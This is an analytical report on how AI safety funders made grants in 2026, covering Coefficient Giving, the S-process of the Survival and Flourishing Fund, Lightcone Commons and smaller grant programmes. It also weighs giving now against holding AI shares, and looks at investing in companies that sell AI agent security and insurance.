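By September 2026, Coefficient Giving had come close to Karnofsky's aim. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigates it. Coefficient has also shortened its investigations and removed steps that caused delays, especially for grants that are clearly good enough. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute, which will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

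Coefficient's grants are getting larger. Most of its grants of over $20 million for reducing global catastrophic risks date from 2026. The largest for AI safety, $160 million, went to Resolution, which is too new to have a track record but is led by an experienced researcher, Geoffrey Irving. Staff also encourage existing grantees to propose bigger budgets, and they recruit founders for organisations they think should exist.

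An investigator is less likely to question whether an idea is any good if they came up with it than if it arrived in an application. The second person's approval therefore matters more when a funder invents a project, chooses its founder and pays for it.

### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses the S-process, which lets evaluators disagree without having to compromise. Each evaluator draws a curve for each applicant, showing how much good the next dollar would do at every level of funding. The curves usually fall, because an applicant's most useful plans are funded first. The evaluators then discuss the applicants, watch a simulation of where the money would go, and revise their curves.

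The funder draws the same kind of curve for each evaluator, showing how much the funder values another dollar spent as that evaluator recommends. An algorithm then hands out the money in small steps. At each step, it picks the evaluator whose next dollar the funder values most and gives that dollar to the applicant for whom the evaluator values it most. The funder can still adjust the result.

Suppose a funder has $3 million and two evaluators, Ines and Omar. A laboratory that develops verification methods, a policy institute and a group that organises Track II talks each ask for $1.5 million. To keep the example short, the algorithm moves $500,000 at a time. The evaluators give these scores to each successive $500,000:

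| Evaluator and applicant | First $500,000 | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines, verification laboratory | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Ines, policy institute | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Ines, talks group | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Omar, verification laboratory | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Omar, policy institute | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Omar, talks group | 9 | 7 | 4 |

The funder trusts Ines a little more than Omar. They score successive amounts spent as she advises at 10, 8, 6 and 4, and as he advises at 9, 5 and 3. The algorithm takes the six highest scores in order, which selects Ines, Omar, Ines, Ines, Omar and Ines.

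1. Ines gives $500,000 to the laboratory, which she scores at 10.
2. Omar gives $500,000 to the talks group, which he scores at 9.
3. Ines gives the laboratory a second $500,000, because her score of 8 still beats the institute's 7.
4. Ines gives $500,000 to the institute, because a third payment to the laboratory would score only 5.
5. Omar would have given the institute its first $500,000, but Ines has already paid it. He scores a second payment to the institute at 5 and a second to the talks group at 7, so he chooses the talks group.
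6. Ines gives the laboratory its third $500,000, which she scores at 5, ahead of 4 for the institute.

The laboratory receives $1.5 million, the talks group $1 million and the institute $500,000. If the funder had averaged the two evaluators' scores, each applicant would have received $1 million. The S-process gives the laboratory more because Ines believes in it strongly, even though Omar thinks it is nearly useless.

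An evaluator can gain by giving false scores. If Ines gave the institute's first $500,000 a score of zero, Omar would fund it at the fifth step, and she could use her last turn to give the institute a second $500,000. The result would be slightly better by her true scores, and the talks group would lose $500,000. But her curve for the institute would have to rise from 0 to 4, which would look odd. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has evaluated grants for the fund four times, writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that people can game the system only in obvious ways.

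The process lets unusual ideas through, but it will also let some bad ones through, even if every evaluator is honest. Omar cannot stop a grant he thinks is harmful if Ines has the money to make it. If each of twelve evaluators has an independent 10% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, there is a 72% chance that at least one of them will back it.

### The 2026 round

In its main round for 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund ran the S-process with more money and more applicants than before. Applications closed on April 22, and the fund announced its recommendations on September 30. Manifund reports that by mid-October, after some revisions, they totalled $63.13 million in 115 grants to 114 organisations. The fund had expected $14 million to $28 million. Jaan Tallinn's share alone, $34.1 million, exceeded that range, so Dustin Moskovitz's arrival as a second funder does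 not fully explain the difference.

| Source of the recommendation | Expected | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $10M–$20M | $13.49M |
| Freedom Track | $2M–$4M | $31.22M |
| Fairness Track | No figure here | $8.02M |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | No figure here | $10.40M |

The last row is an artificial evaluator that combines the views of the real ones. According to the *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, the fund planned to give the Main Track the largest budget and six evaluators, with the other two tracks sharing the remaining six. The planned budgets were not binding, because under the S-process the funders decide how much to trust each evaluator only at the end. Tallinn and Moskovitz may have found the Freedom Track's evaluators more convincing. But an applicant who read the fund's estimates in April would have been badly mistaken about where the money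 was going.

Ethan Ashkie, who runs Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company that manages the process, wrote in September that the round had caused "confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators, delays in grant decisions". The company also declined to handle some grants the evaluators had recommended. It says it does not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work that would predictably inflame public debate about AI.

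To help with disputed cases, the company invited nine organisations onto an advisory panel. It has named only four: the Foundation for American Innovation and three AI safety groups, FAR.AI, CHAI and the Center for AI Safety. It asked members to support, oppose or abstain on each of 30 to 35 proposed grants. The company says the panel has no decision-making power, and that it was wrong to say in earlier messages that the panel could approve or veto grants. The panel could spot a harmful project that one enthusiastic evaluator has missed. It could also favour established groups, since organisations in a field may not welcome new competitors for funding.

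One of the evaluators published a much broader complaint, *SFF is very suboptimal*, before the results came out. The fund asked evaluators to spend about 30 hours on the round, including one hour glancing at 150 to 200 applications and rating their interest in each. That leaves about 20 seconds per application. They also had to form opinions on at least 50. If they had spent all 30 hours on those 50, they would have had 36 minutes for each. The evaluator who wrote the complaint did not read any application in full.

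Some evaluators also drew curves that did not match their own views. One experienced evaluator's curves implied that no applicant could do anything useful with more than $1.7 million, and the evaluator changed them after a colleague objected. In the example above, a similar mistake in Ines's scores would have moved money without anyone noticing. Because the evaluators change, nobody is responsible for tracking an applicant from year to year.

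The organisers replied with several corrections, including that evaluators could divide the applications among themselves and that faster grants worth more than $8 million had gone out in April and May. But they confirmed that applications had risen from about 120 in 2025 to about 200. Mowshowitz thought the criticisms were valid and that evaluators could not keep track of so many applicants, but he still viewed the fund positively overall. Even the critic guessed that the fund's decisions achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same budget.

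### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons is an attempt at a faster S-process. Oliver Habryka, whose team helped build the Survival and Flourishing Fund's software, launched it in July 2026. Funders and evaluators each state the order in which they would spend their money, and people who want to support the same project share its cost in proportion to their budgets. In the example with Ines and Omar, by contrast, whoever had the first turn paid.

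Suppose one funder has $2 million and would give a project up to $100,000, while another has $1 million and would give it up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 two to one, so the first funder pays about $67,000 and the second about $33,000. The second funder then pays the remaining $50,000 alone.

Evaluators do not have to look at every application, so they should be less likely to give each one only a 20-second reading. Funders can read the evaluators' debates before deciding whom to follow. Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026) estimates that a funder needs about 10 hours to choose among unfamiliar evaluators, or 50 to choose projects directly. Applications for the first round closed on August 23, recommendations were due two months later, and funders then had two months to pay. At launch the platform expected the round to give $15 million to $25 million, but by November 1 it expected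 about $45 million.

The platform charges funders 3% on top of their grants, and evaluators receive another 2% of the money that follows their advice. This payment makes it easier to recruit good evaluators, but they earn nothing for advising a funder to wait. *Lightcone Commons: what I funded and why* (2026) describes how one evaluator directed about $5 million and earned $100,000. The evaluator had not expected to direct so much money and would have spent more time on the work had they known.

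Between 30% and 40% of that money went to people the evaluator was close to or had another conflict of interest with. The evaluator's list included $150,000 for a forecasting organisation where the evaluator works part time. The evaluator told the funders about these conflicts, and some of them refused particular grants. But disclosure helps only if funders then check the grants, and many use the platform because they lack the time to do so. The public can check even less, since some recipients, mainly policy groups, asked to remain private.

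In Lightcone Commons, no funder or evaluator can block a grant that someone else wants to make, so one person who misjudges a harmful project can get it funded. Lightcone Commons shares this weakness with the S-process and has no equivalent of the advisory panel.

### Small grants and pooled funds

Regranting is quicker still. A donor gives a budget to a regrantor, who makes grants without asking for approval. On Manifund's platform, a grant can take only days. About 167 projects there received $7.05 million in the first ten months of 2026, an average of roughly $42,000 each.

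For urgent cases, the two larger platforms let individuals make grants from budgets they control. About 40 people can make "speculation grants" for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, each from a budget of $400,000 to $500,000. Lightcone Commons has "direct grantors", who also use their own judgement. If a direct grantor gives a project $10,000 and the next round also supports it, the first $10,000 of that round's award goes back to the grantor's budget. A grantor who often picks projects that the next round doesn't support will therefore run out of money.

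BlueDot Impact, the training organisation, makes even smaller grants. By November it had given $9.15 million in 1,276 grants, about $7,200 on average. Applying for one of its Rapid Grants of up to $20,000 takes about 15 minutes, and a decision takes five days on average. A mistake on a grant this small costs little, and a researcher who needs a computer or a plane ticket should not have to wait five months for the money.

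Donors to a pooled fund save time but give up control over individual grants. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has about one full-time staff member and no open application process, and has made more than 150 grants since September 2023. The Alignment Project, a pooled fund for technical research, is more like a conventional science funder. More than 800 applicants entered its first round, 101 submitted full proposals and 60 received grants, according to the UK AI Security Institute.

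| Procedure | Who decides | When judges disagree | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Investigator and one approver | The approver can refuse | 12 days in one case; up to 3 months for some open calls |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, main round | Evaluators, weighted by funders | Each backs their own choices | 5 months |
| Lightcone Commons | Evaluators and funders | Each backs their own choices; those who agree share the cost | About 2 months |
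| Manifund regranting | One regrantor | One person's approval is enough | Days |
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | BlueDot's staff | No published rule | 5 days on average |

### Is money waiting for grantmakers?

In May 2026, Luke Muehlhauser, who leads a team of grantmakers at Coefficient, argued that the field's main shortage was of grantmakers. He wrote that dozens of philanthropists hoped to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years, but very few people could find and check projects for them. He estimated that a new grantmaker at Coefficient would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and that if Coefficient hired one fewer, that money would usually sit in an account for another year.

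Scott Alexander, a blogger who has evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, was not convinced. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well, even by Coefficient's standards: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. He also pointed out that the fund takes on temporary evaluators who move millions of dollars after a month or two. He argued that if they do this well, Coefficient could do the same, and if the work is too hard for them, the fund is doing harm and should stop.

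Muehlhauser did not discuss the five organisations individually, but he gave four reasons why a good organisation might still need money. It might want other donors so that it depends less on Coefficient. Its extra plans might be useful but less valuable than Coefficient's other options. It might be able to use more money than it could at the time of its last grant, and Coefficient could not recheck every grantee every few months. Or it might be waiting for a review that nobody had time to do.

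He also said that some of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grantees looked worse to people with private information. His new staff would spend most of their time on work that the fund's evaluators rarely do, such as identifying a missing organisation and persuading someone to found it.

The last two of Muehlhauser's four reasons support both sides. Coefficient was short of staff, as he said, but a quick top-up for a familiar organisation takes little staff time, as Alexander said. The main disagreement, over the second reason, is whether another $10 million for METR would do more good than the same money spent a year later on a project that a new grantmaker had found.

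Coefficient could provide much of the evidence to settle this. It could publish how many hours each kind of grant takes and how often a full review of an existing grantee changes the decision. If reviews nearly always end in approval, Coefficient could safely skip many of them. It could also randomly choose half of a group of waiting organisations and give them quick top-ups. Independent judges could later compare the extra work with that of newly founded projects. If the new projects were much better, Muehlhauser would have a strong case for hiring.

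Events since May support Alexander's view that some of the delay came from Coefficient's procedures. Coefficient committed $352 million in August alone, which it attributes to shorter investigations, fewer approvals and larger grants as well as hiring. But in September it still described staff time as its main constraint, and the $1 billion it expects to commit this year already comes to about $23 million for each of the 43 people Manifund counts on its AI teams. By mid-October its website listed no open jobs, which could mean it had filled them or had paused hiring.

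### Speed and error

If advanced AI is coming soon, a project that starts late has less time to make a difference. Coefficient argues that money now is worth more to organisations than money in two years, because they need time to hire and plan. Slow decisions also drive away people who cannot go without a salary for five months. But fast decisions leave less time to discover that a project is harmful, and large grants make any harm worse.

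Suppose a funder is considering 20 grants of equal size. Eighteen would each do one unit of good and two would each do one unit of harm, so approving all 20 at once produces a net benefit of 16 units. A six-month review would catch one harmful grant and let the funder move its money to a good project, which raises the net benefit to 18. But if advanced AI is three years away and the work is useful only until then, the review takes a sixth of the available time, and the net benefit falls to 15. If advanced AI is ten years away, the review takes a twentieth of the time, and the net benefit is 17.1. The review is worthwhile if the funder has more than four and a half years.

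If only one of the 20 grants is harmful, and the review has a 50% chance of catching it, the funder needs more than nine and a half years. Quick approval therefore makes most sense for work that is unlikely to do harm, such as training officials. A grant to people close to an AI company, or for a campaign that might provoke a backlash, deserves a slower review even if time is short.

A funder can also pay in stages. Coefficient's $10 million for Tsimerman was an initial grant, so the institute can begin before later funding is decided. When the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommendation in October, its funders could keep any money they had not yet paid. Staged funding works less well for an organisation that has to offer several years of job security or compete with AI companies for staff.

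Having several small funders gives some protection against a large one's mistakes, provided they judge applications independently. But they often share advisers and friends, and Moskovitz's money now supports Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons. If all three reject an applicant, the idea may be bad, or the applicant may be unknown to the few dozen people whose opinions all three rely on.

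## Giving now, or holding AI stocks and giving later

A donor who invests $100 million instead of giving it away might have $107 million to give next year. Waiting makes sense only if the investment grows faster than the usefulness of each dollar falls. If *r* is the yearly return and *f* is the share of its usefulness that a dollar loses in a year, the donor should wait when

(1 + *r*) · (1 − *f*) > 1

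For small numbers, this means that *r* must be larger than *f*.

### What a year's delay costs

Short timelines raise *f*. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that advanced AI arrives and, whether the outcome is good or bad, grants can no longer change the risk. A dollar held for a year then loses 10% of its expected usefulness.

New donors raise *f* too, because they fund the best projects first. If a field's impact grows with the logarithm of its spending, doubling the spending halves the value of the next dollar. On that assumption, the jump in giving funders expected for 2026 cut the value of the next dollar by 69%. A donor who waited out that year would have needed to more than triple their money to break even. The real loss was probably smaller, because the field also trained people and founded organisations that could use the extra money.

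Some work takes years, however much a donor later spends on it. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives the example of building a community of AI safety researchers in China, which is most valuable if advanced AI is a long way off but still has to start early. A donor who expects advanced AI to arrive late therefore can't postpone all their giving.

Learning lowers *f*, since a donor who waits can see which laws passed and which organisations did well. AI may also make later dollars more useful, if they can buy a lot of cheap, skilled research. But a foundation that waits until AI systems can do all its work may have to trust those systems before anyone knows how to make them trustworthy.

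Suppose a donor expects a 7% return, a 10% chance that grants stop mattering, a 15% rise in other people's spending, and a 5% gain from learning. One dollar held for a year then does as much good as 88 cents given today:

1.07 × 0.90 × (1 / 1.15) × 1.05 = 0.88

With these numbers, the donor should wait only if they expect a return above about 22%, as some holders of AI shares do.

### Patient philanthropy

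The economist Philip Trammell has made the best-known case for waiting. In *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell, 2020), he argues that patient philanthropists, who do not value a benefit less just because it comes later, should invest most of their money in most circumstances.

Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, starts from a standard formula for the share of a budget to spend each year:

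*α* = *r* − (*r* − *δ*) / *γ*

Here *δ* is the funder's impatience, and *γ* measures how quickly extra spending in any one year loses its value. A constant yearly chance that grants stop mattering has the same effect as impatience, so *δ* can include it. When *γ* is 1, the logarithmic case, the formula reduces to *δ*, so someone who sees a 10% yearly chance that grants stop mattering should spend 10% a year, whatever the investment return. If *γ* is 2 and the return is 5%, they should spend 7.5% a year. If *δ* is zero and *γ* is 1, there is no best plan, because waiting a little longer always looks better.

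The formula assumes a single funder. When two funders with different levels of patience support the same cause, Trammell finds that the impatient one pays for everything early and the patient one pays for everything later. The impatient funder also spends faster, knowing that the patient one will still have money. If impatient people control nearly all of a cause's money, requiring a patient funder to pay out a minimum each year could harm that funder's aims almost as much as confiscating its money. This is an argument for donor-advised funds over private foundations, which have a minimum payout.

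*Two arguments against patient philanthropy* replies that saving for an emergency does not require a patient foundation, because donors can hold their own money and active foundations can redirect their spending. The argument for waiting is also much better developed for poverty than for AI. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, which supports waiting, concedes that there is no simple model or empirical finding on how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time.

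### A spending schedule for AI safety

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a model for this case. ("AGI", artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can do.) One imaginary funder controls all the money for AI safety and divides it each year between research, influence over how companies and governments develop AI, and saving. The three stocks change as follows:

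- money grows with investment returns and falls with spending;
- research grows with spending, at a diminishing rate, and slowly goes out of date;
- influence also grows with spending, but half of it fades in about 2.8 years, and competition makes it more expensive to buy.

Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is, *S*. The probability that AGI goes well if it arrives in year *t* follows an S-shaped curve:

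*Q*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*l*(*S* − *S*₀)))

The constants *l* and *S*₀ represent how hard the problem is. The funder then chooses the spending schedule that maximises the average of *Q* over all possible arrival dates, with a 2% yearly discount for other catastrophes. These are the model's approximate spending rates for 2022 to 2030, as a share of capital per year:

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
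|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

Cook and Corlouer put actual spending at no more than 3% a year. They estimated that the best schedule would usually do 5% to 15% better than giving away each year's investment gains. Most of the benefit therefore comes from spending enough to stop the capital from growing, and less from finding the exact rate.

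Forecasts have since moved towards the earlier dates on the left of the table. In October 2022 the median forecast for AGI on Metaculus, a forecasting website, was 2040. By July 2026 Metaculus's list of questions showed October 2032 for the first general AI system, which was about six years away, compared with about eight in the model's earliest case.

The model's inputs, of which there are around 40, are much weaker than its equations. Cook writes that he spent at least five minutes on each input, "sometimes no more". The model assumes that spending cannot delay AGI, which leaves out a main purpose of an agreement to pause. It also assumes that money grows smoothly, by 20% a year at first. But more than half of the $32.3 billion from which Cook and Corlouer estimated the available funding was Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune, and FTX collapsed within weeks of their essay's publication on October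 24, 2022.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the essay thought a 2% yearly risk from other catastrophes was far too high and found it odd that spending peaks after the most likely date for AGI. In another model, from *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, recommended spending never exceeds 5% a year, even with short timelines. One likely reason is that this model also includes the value of money left over after AGI arrives, while Cook and Corlouer count only the chance that AGI goes well.

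Cook and Corlouer also tested a "fire alarm", a period just before AGI when funders know it is coming and can spend quickly. They found that being able to spend 10% of the money over six months made the outcome 36% better. Cook later acknowledged that Trammell had found a problem in how they modelled this period, but has not recalculated the results. Cook now guesses that money probably won't be useful in those last months, which is a reason to give faster.

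### Mission hedging

A donor who gives 10% a year still has to invest the other 90%. One option is mission hedging, which means investing a charitable endowment in assets that gain value when the problem the charity fights gets worse. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran introduced the strategy and published it in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (Roth Tran, 2019). For example, a foundation that fights lung cancer might buy tobacco shares, so that if more people smoke, it has more money to help them quit.

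For AI, let *W* be the donor's wealth, *A* the level of AI progress, and *U*(*W*, *A*) the value the donor places on the result. Let *U*_W be the usefulness of one more dollar. Hedging requires *U*_W to rise with *A*, so that money does more good when AI is more advanced. In the working paper, Roth Tran (2017) shows that moving a small part of the endowment from an ordinary asset *k* to a hedge *j* changes expected value in proportion to

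E[*U*_W] · E[*r*_j − *r*_k] + Cov(*U*_W, *r*_j − *r*_k)

The first term is the difference in average returns, weighted by the average usefulness of a dollar. The second is a covariance, which is positive if the hedge tends to do better than the ordinary asset when dollars are more useful. A foundation can therefore accept a somewhat lower average return on the hedge if the covariance is large enough.

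Hauke Hillebrandt, who extended the idea to AI and other causes, gives the example of a $1 million climate endowment that donates only its profits. In the example, two futures are equally likely.

| | Mild warming | Severe warming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy years gained per $1,000 | 10 | 100 | |
| Profit from ordinary shares | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Profit from oil shares | $10,000 | $60,000 | $35,000 |
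| Healthy years gained with ordinary shares | 500 | 5,000 | 2,750 |
| Healthy years gained with oil shares | 100 | 6,000 | 3,050 |

The oil shares earn 30% less but do 11% more good. This advantage shrinks to about 0.5% if the endowment also gives away the original $1 million, and disappears if a dollar is less than four times as useful under severe warming as under mild warming.

It is less clear that dollars become more useful as AI advances. If progress is fast, others may have less time to solve the problem, so each grant matters more. But progress may be so fast that grants come too late. If so, a donor would want more money in the scenario where progress is slow, and should avoid AI shares. Hillebrandt allows for a middle case, where money becomes more useful for a while and then suddenly less so.

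Buying the shares could also speed up AI. Roth Tran cites a model in which ethical investors would need to hold about 20% of all investments in a polluting firm to push it to clean up. Buying existing shares on a stock exchange therefore probably makes little difference. Putting new money into a young AI company, however, may pay for research that would not otherwise happen.

Roth Tran told the American Economic Association (2019) that the strategy suits foundations with one specific target. An institution without such a target, like a university, might reasonably sell its oil shares.

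### Dickens's comparison

Roth Tran's formula shows when a little hedging helps, but not how much a donor should do. Michael Dickens, who writes about investing for charity, tried to answer this in 2022. In his model, the usefulness of a dollar rises in proportion to AI progress and falls as the donor gets richer. The best share of the portfolio to put into the hedge is then

*h* = *ρ* · *σ*_A / (*γ* · *σ*_h)

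Here *ρ* is the correlation between the hedge and AI progress, the two *σ* terms are their volatilities (standard deviations of yearly changes), and *γ* is the donor's risk aversion. With a correlation of 0.2, volatilities of 14% for AI progress and 20% for the hedge, and a *γ* of 2, the share is 7%. Dickens's overall range for the share is 5% to 20%.

He then asked whether a donor with half their money in a single company and half in a diversified portfolio should sell some of the single company to buy a hedge or to buy more of the diversified portfolio. Dickens found that diversification usually did better, as long as the donor used leverage (investing borrowed money as well as their own). He assumed that a global mix of shares and bonds would return 5% with a volatility of 9%, and that borrowing cost 2%. A donor willing to accept a volatility of 30% could invest 3.3 times their own money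 in this mix and expect a return of about 12%. The AI hedge would return 7% with a volatility of 25%.

The hedge did better than the global mix only if AI progress was volatile and the hedge followed it closely:

| Volatility of AI progress | Correlation at which the hedge does better |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 or more |
| 15% | 0.3 or more |
| 10% | 0.5 or more |
| Under 10% | No plausible correlation |

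Dickens used company revenues, test scores and forecasts to estimate the volatility at between 4% and 20%. Semiconductor shares had a correlation of only 0.17 with AI test scores, barely more than the 0.15 for the S&P 500. He thought a donor could hope for a correlation of about 0.5 at most. In a second version, where money grows until advanced AI arrives, the hedge never did better. He thought there was a 70% chance that AI safety donors should not move more money into a hedge.

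Several of these inputs favour the hedge more today. Dickens's data ended in 2021, when the companies doing the most AI research earned nearly all their money from other things. Since Anthropic listed its shares, investors have been able to buy a company whose profits depend directly on AI. Many donors also cannot or will not borrow more than twice their own wealth to invest, and Dickens agreed that such donors should probably hedge. If borrowing cost 5% instead of 2%, leverage would add nothing to the expected return on his global mix, unless that return had risen as well.

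A donor may also buy AI shares expecting them to beat the market. In one of Dickens's cases that were less favourable to hedging, an extra return of one percentage point a year was enough to make AI shares the better choice. But buying for this reason is an ordinary bet on prices, and the donor should ask why other investors have not already made it.

### Volatility drag

Large ups and downs reduce long-run growth even when the average yearly return stays the same. A share that gains 50% one year and loses 50% the next has an average return of zero, but its owner has lost a quarter of their money. The approximate rule is

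growth rate = average return − (volatility² / 2)

An investment with an average annual return of 6.1% typically grows by 5% a year if its volatility is 15%, but by about 1.6% if its volatility is 30%. After ten years, $100 million would typically become $163 million in the first case and $117 million in the second. A volatility of 60%, which is not unusual for a chipmaker's shares, lowers growth by 18 percentage points a year.

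The drag does not lower the average outcome, since both investments turn $100 million into $181 million on average. But in the volatile case, a few huge gains make up for many poor results. That should matter a good deal to most donors, unless they could use every extra dollar equally well, because the tenth billion usually does less good than the first.

Investors can't rely on earning higher returns for taking a risk they could avoid by owning more companies. The finance scholar Hendrik Bessembinder studied about 26,000 American stocks going back to 1926. Most returned less over their lifetimes than short-term government debt, and 4% of the companies produced all of the market's net gain. An AI company may well be among the next 4%, but investors outside the company think so too, and its share price may already reflect that.

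### When many donors own the same shares

Some donors can choose whether to take this risk, but others have little choice, including the many Anthropic employees whose shares are still under a lock-up, a temporary ban on selling. When Anthropic's staff could sell some shares in April 2026, so many kept theirs that buyers could not get as many as they wanted. Keeping them has been profitable so far, but chip and AI hardware companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value in July, and Anthropic's shares have been volatile since their listing.

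A fall in AI shares would leave many funders with less to give at the same time. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth depends on the value of OpenAI, and the wealth of the expected new donors depends mostly on the value of Anthropic. Funders would have to reject projects they would once have supported, as Open Philanthropy did after FTX collapsed. Organisations that had hired staff expecting more money would have to lay them off. A donor with cash could then do an unusual amount of good.

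Defenders of mission hedging reply that a crash would probably mean AI was progressing more slowly, so the field would need less money. That is true of some crashes, but AI shares can also fall because interest rates rise, or because competition forces AI companies to lower their prices while the technology keeps improving. The risk would then be as high as before, with less money to reduce it.

Dickens argues that donors who share a goal should look at their combined portfolio. If the ideal hedge is 5% to 20% of a portfolio, and most of the field's future money is already in AI companies, the field has far more than it needs. A donor whose money comes from property or retail might still buy some AI shares for their own portfolio, but the field would be better off if they didn't. Selling AI shares also reduces a donor's financial interest in rapid AI progress.

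### A donor with $1 billion in one AI company

Suppose a donor has $1 billion of shares in one AI company and intends all of it for AI governance. The shares are already in a donor-advised fund, which can sell them without paying capital gains tax, and no lock-up applies.

The donor first decides how much to give over the next year. With a 10% yearly chance that grants stop mattering and a *γ* of 1, the spending formula yields $100 million, compared with $50 million for a 5% chance and $200 million for a 20% chance. The rates in Cook and Corlouer's table would yield between $50 million and $350 million. Even $100 million would add 5% to what the thirteen funders expected to give in 2026, so the donor may struggle to find enough good projects. But if Anthropic's employees start giving in 2027, the best projects may soon have other funders, which is a reason to give early.

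The donor then decides how much of the remaining $900 million to keep in the company. Suppose that over three years AI advances either quickly or slowly, and the shares either double or fall by 60%, with equal chances in both cases. A diversified portfolio gains 20% whatever happens, so the two investments have the same average return. Let *m* be how many times more useful a dollar is if AI advances quickly. If usefulness grows with the logarithm of the donor's wealth, the best share to keep is

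1.5 × correlation × (*m* − 1) / (*m* + 1)

| How much more useful a dollar is if AI is fast (*m*) | Correlation 1 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No more useful | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 times | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| 3 times | 75% | 38% | 15% |
| 5 times | 100% | 50% | 20% |

A donor who expects a threefold difference and a correlation of 0.5 should keep about $340 million in the company and sell about $660 million of shares, using $100 million for grants and investing $560 million elsewhere. They should put part of the proceeds into short-term government bonds, so that a fall in the market does not force them to break promises to grantees. They could also exchange the remaining $340 million for shares in several AI companies, which would still rise if AI advanced quickly but would not depend on one company's success.

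Keeping everything makes sense only if dollars are at least five times as useful in the fast future and the company's shares follow AI progress perfectly. A donor who is sure the shares will beat the market would keep more than the table suggests, but that confidence can be misplaced, as it was for many FTX employees.

The calculation also treats the donor as the only funder. Suppose nine other donors each have $1 billion in similar shares and refuse to sell. If the shares fall by 60%, those nine will have only $3.6 billion, and the first donor's money will matter much more. Given the others' holdings, the first donor should sell everything unless dollars are more than about four times as useful in the fast future and the shares follow AI progress perfectly. If the correlation between the shares and AI progress is 0.5, the first donor should sell everything however useful dollars are in the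 fast future.

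## Investing for profit in AI safety

A donor who sells AI shares could invest part of the proceeds in companies that try to make AI safer, in the hope of profit. The money might then do good twice, first as an investment and later as a grant. But the investment itself does good only if it changes what the company does.

Brest and Born (2013), in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, say an investment has additionality if it enables a company to do more good than it would have done with money from ordinary investors. Suppose a security company wants to raise $40 million and ordinary investors have offered $60 million. If a safety-minded investor supplies $4 million, the company takes $4 million less from ordinary investors and builds the same product. If nobody else would have backed the company, the $4 million could be responsible for everything the company achieves.

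Investors who accept worse terms than the market offers pass this test most easily. Someone who takes a 3% return where others would demand 10% is in effect donating $70,000 a year for each $1 million invested. An investor who wants the full market return has to explain why ordinary investors missed the opportunity. Brest and Born think this can happen in small private markets, where a specialist may know more than other investors or a deal may be too small to interest a big fund. They doubt it is common, and they think buying shares in a large listed company adds nothing.

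The foundation executive Sterling Speirn replied that a deal that fails this test may still help investors learn and build a market over time. For instance, an early backer of AI auditors might show others that audits can make money. That is plausible, but investors could make the same argument for almost any investment.

### Companies that sell safety

Most of the companies that have raised money recently sell to businesses that use AI agents, such as banks and software firms. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which tests and insures agents, raised $15 million in July 2025 (Insurance Journal, 2025). *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026), which relays a podcast, reports that it had raised another $40 million by September 2026. TecnoAndroid's *AIUC-1* gives a total of about €47 million, which is consistent with both figures.

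The other sums below come from Goldman's *AI cybersecurity startup RunSybil, founded by OpenAI’s first security hire* (2026), Kahn's *Geordie AI raises $30 million Series A to be ‘air traffic control’* (2026), Tech.eu's *UK startup AI Score raises $5.4M* (2026) and Exame's *Startup capta US$ 10 milhões para monitorar agentes de IA* (2026).

| Company | What it sells | Raised | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
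| AIUC | Tests, certificates and insurance for agents | $15M, then $40M | July 2025 and September 2026 |
| RunSybil | AI agents that look for security holes in software | $40M | March 2026 |
| Geordie AI | Security and oversight of a company's agents | $30M | May 2026 |
| AI Score | Tracking and control of AI use within a company | $5.4M | September 2026 |
| Harbor | Controls and insurance for agents | $10M | October 2026 |

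These rounds total about $140 million, and the list is surely incomplete. Much of the money came from ordinary venture capital firms. Khosla Ventures led RunSybil's round, and Base10 Partners, Abstract and 8VC backed Harbor. A donor who had joined these rounds on the same terms would probably have changed little.

The products also have only a loose connection to catastrophic risk. A bank wants to know whether its agent will approve a bad loan or leak customers' data. It has little financial reason to check whether the underlying model could help a terrorist make a pathogen, even though that risk matters to everyone.

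### Insurance as a safety inspector

Insurance could do more for safety than the other products, because an insurer loses money when its customers are careless. For this reason, American fire insurers in the 1890s paid for tests of electrical equipment at what became Underwriters Laboratories.

AIUC is trying something similar for AI agents. AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) describes how the voice company ElevenLabs put its agents through more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures. Insurers then used the results to offer a policy. Stan's *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (2026) reports that in August Lovable, whose agents write software, earned the same certificate as ElevenLabs, a step aimed at corporate purchasing departments.

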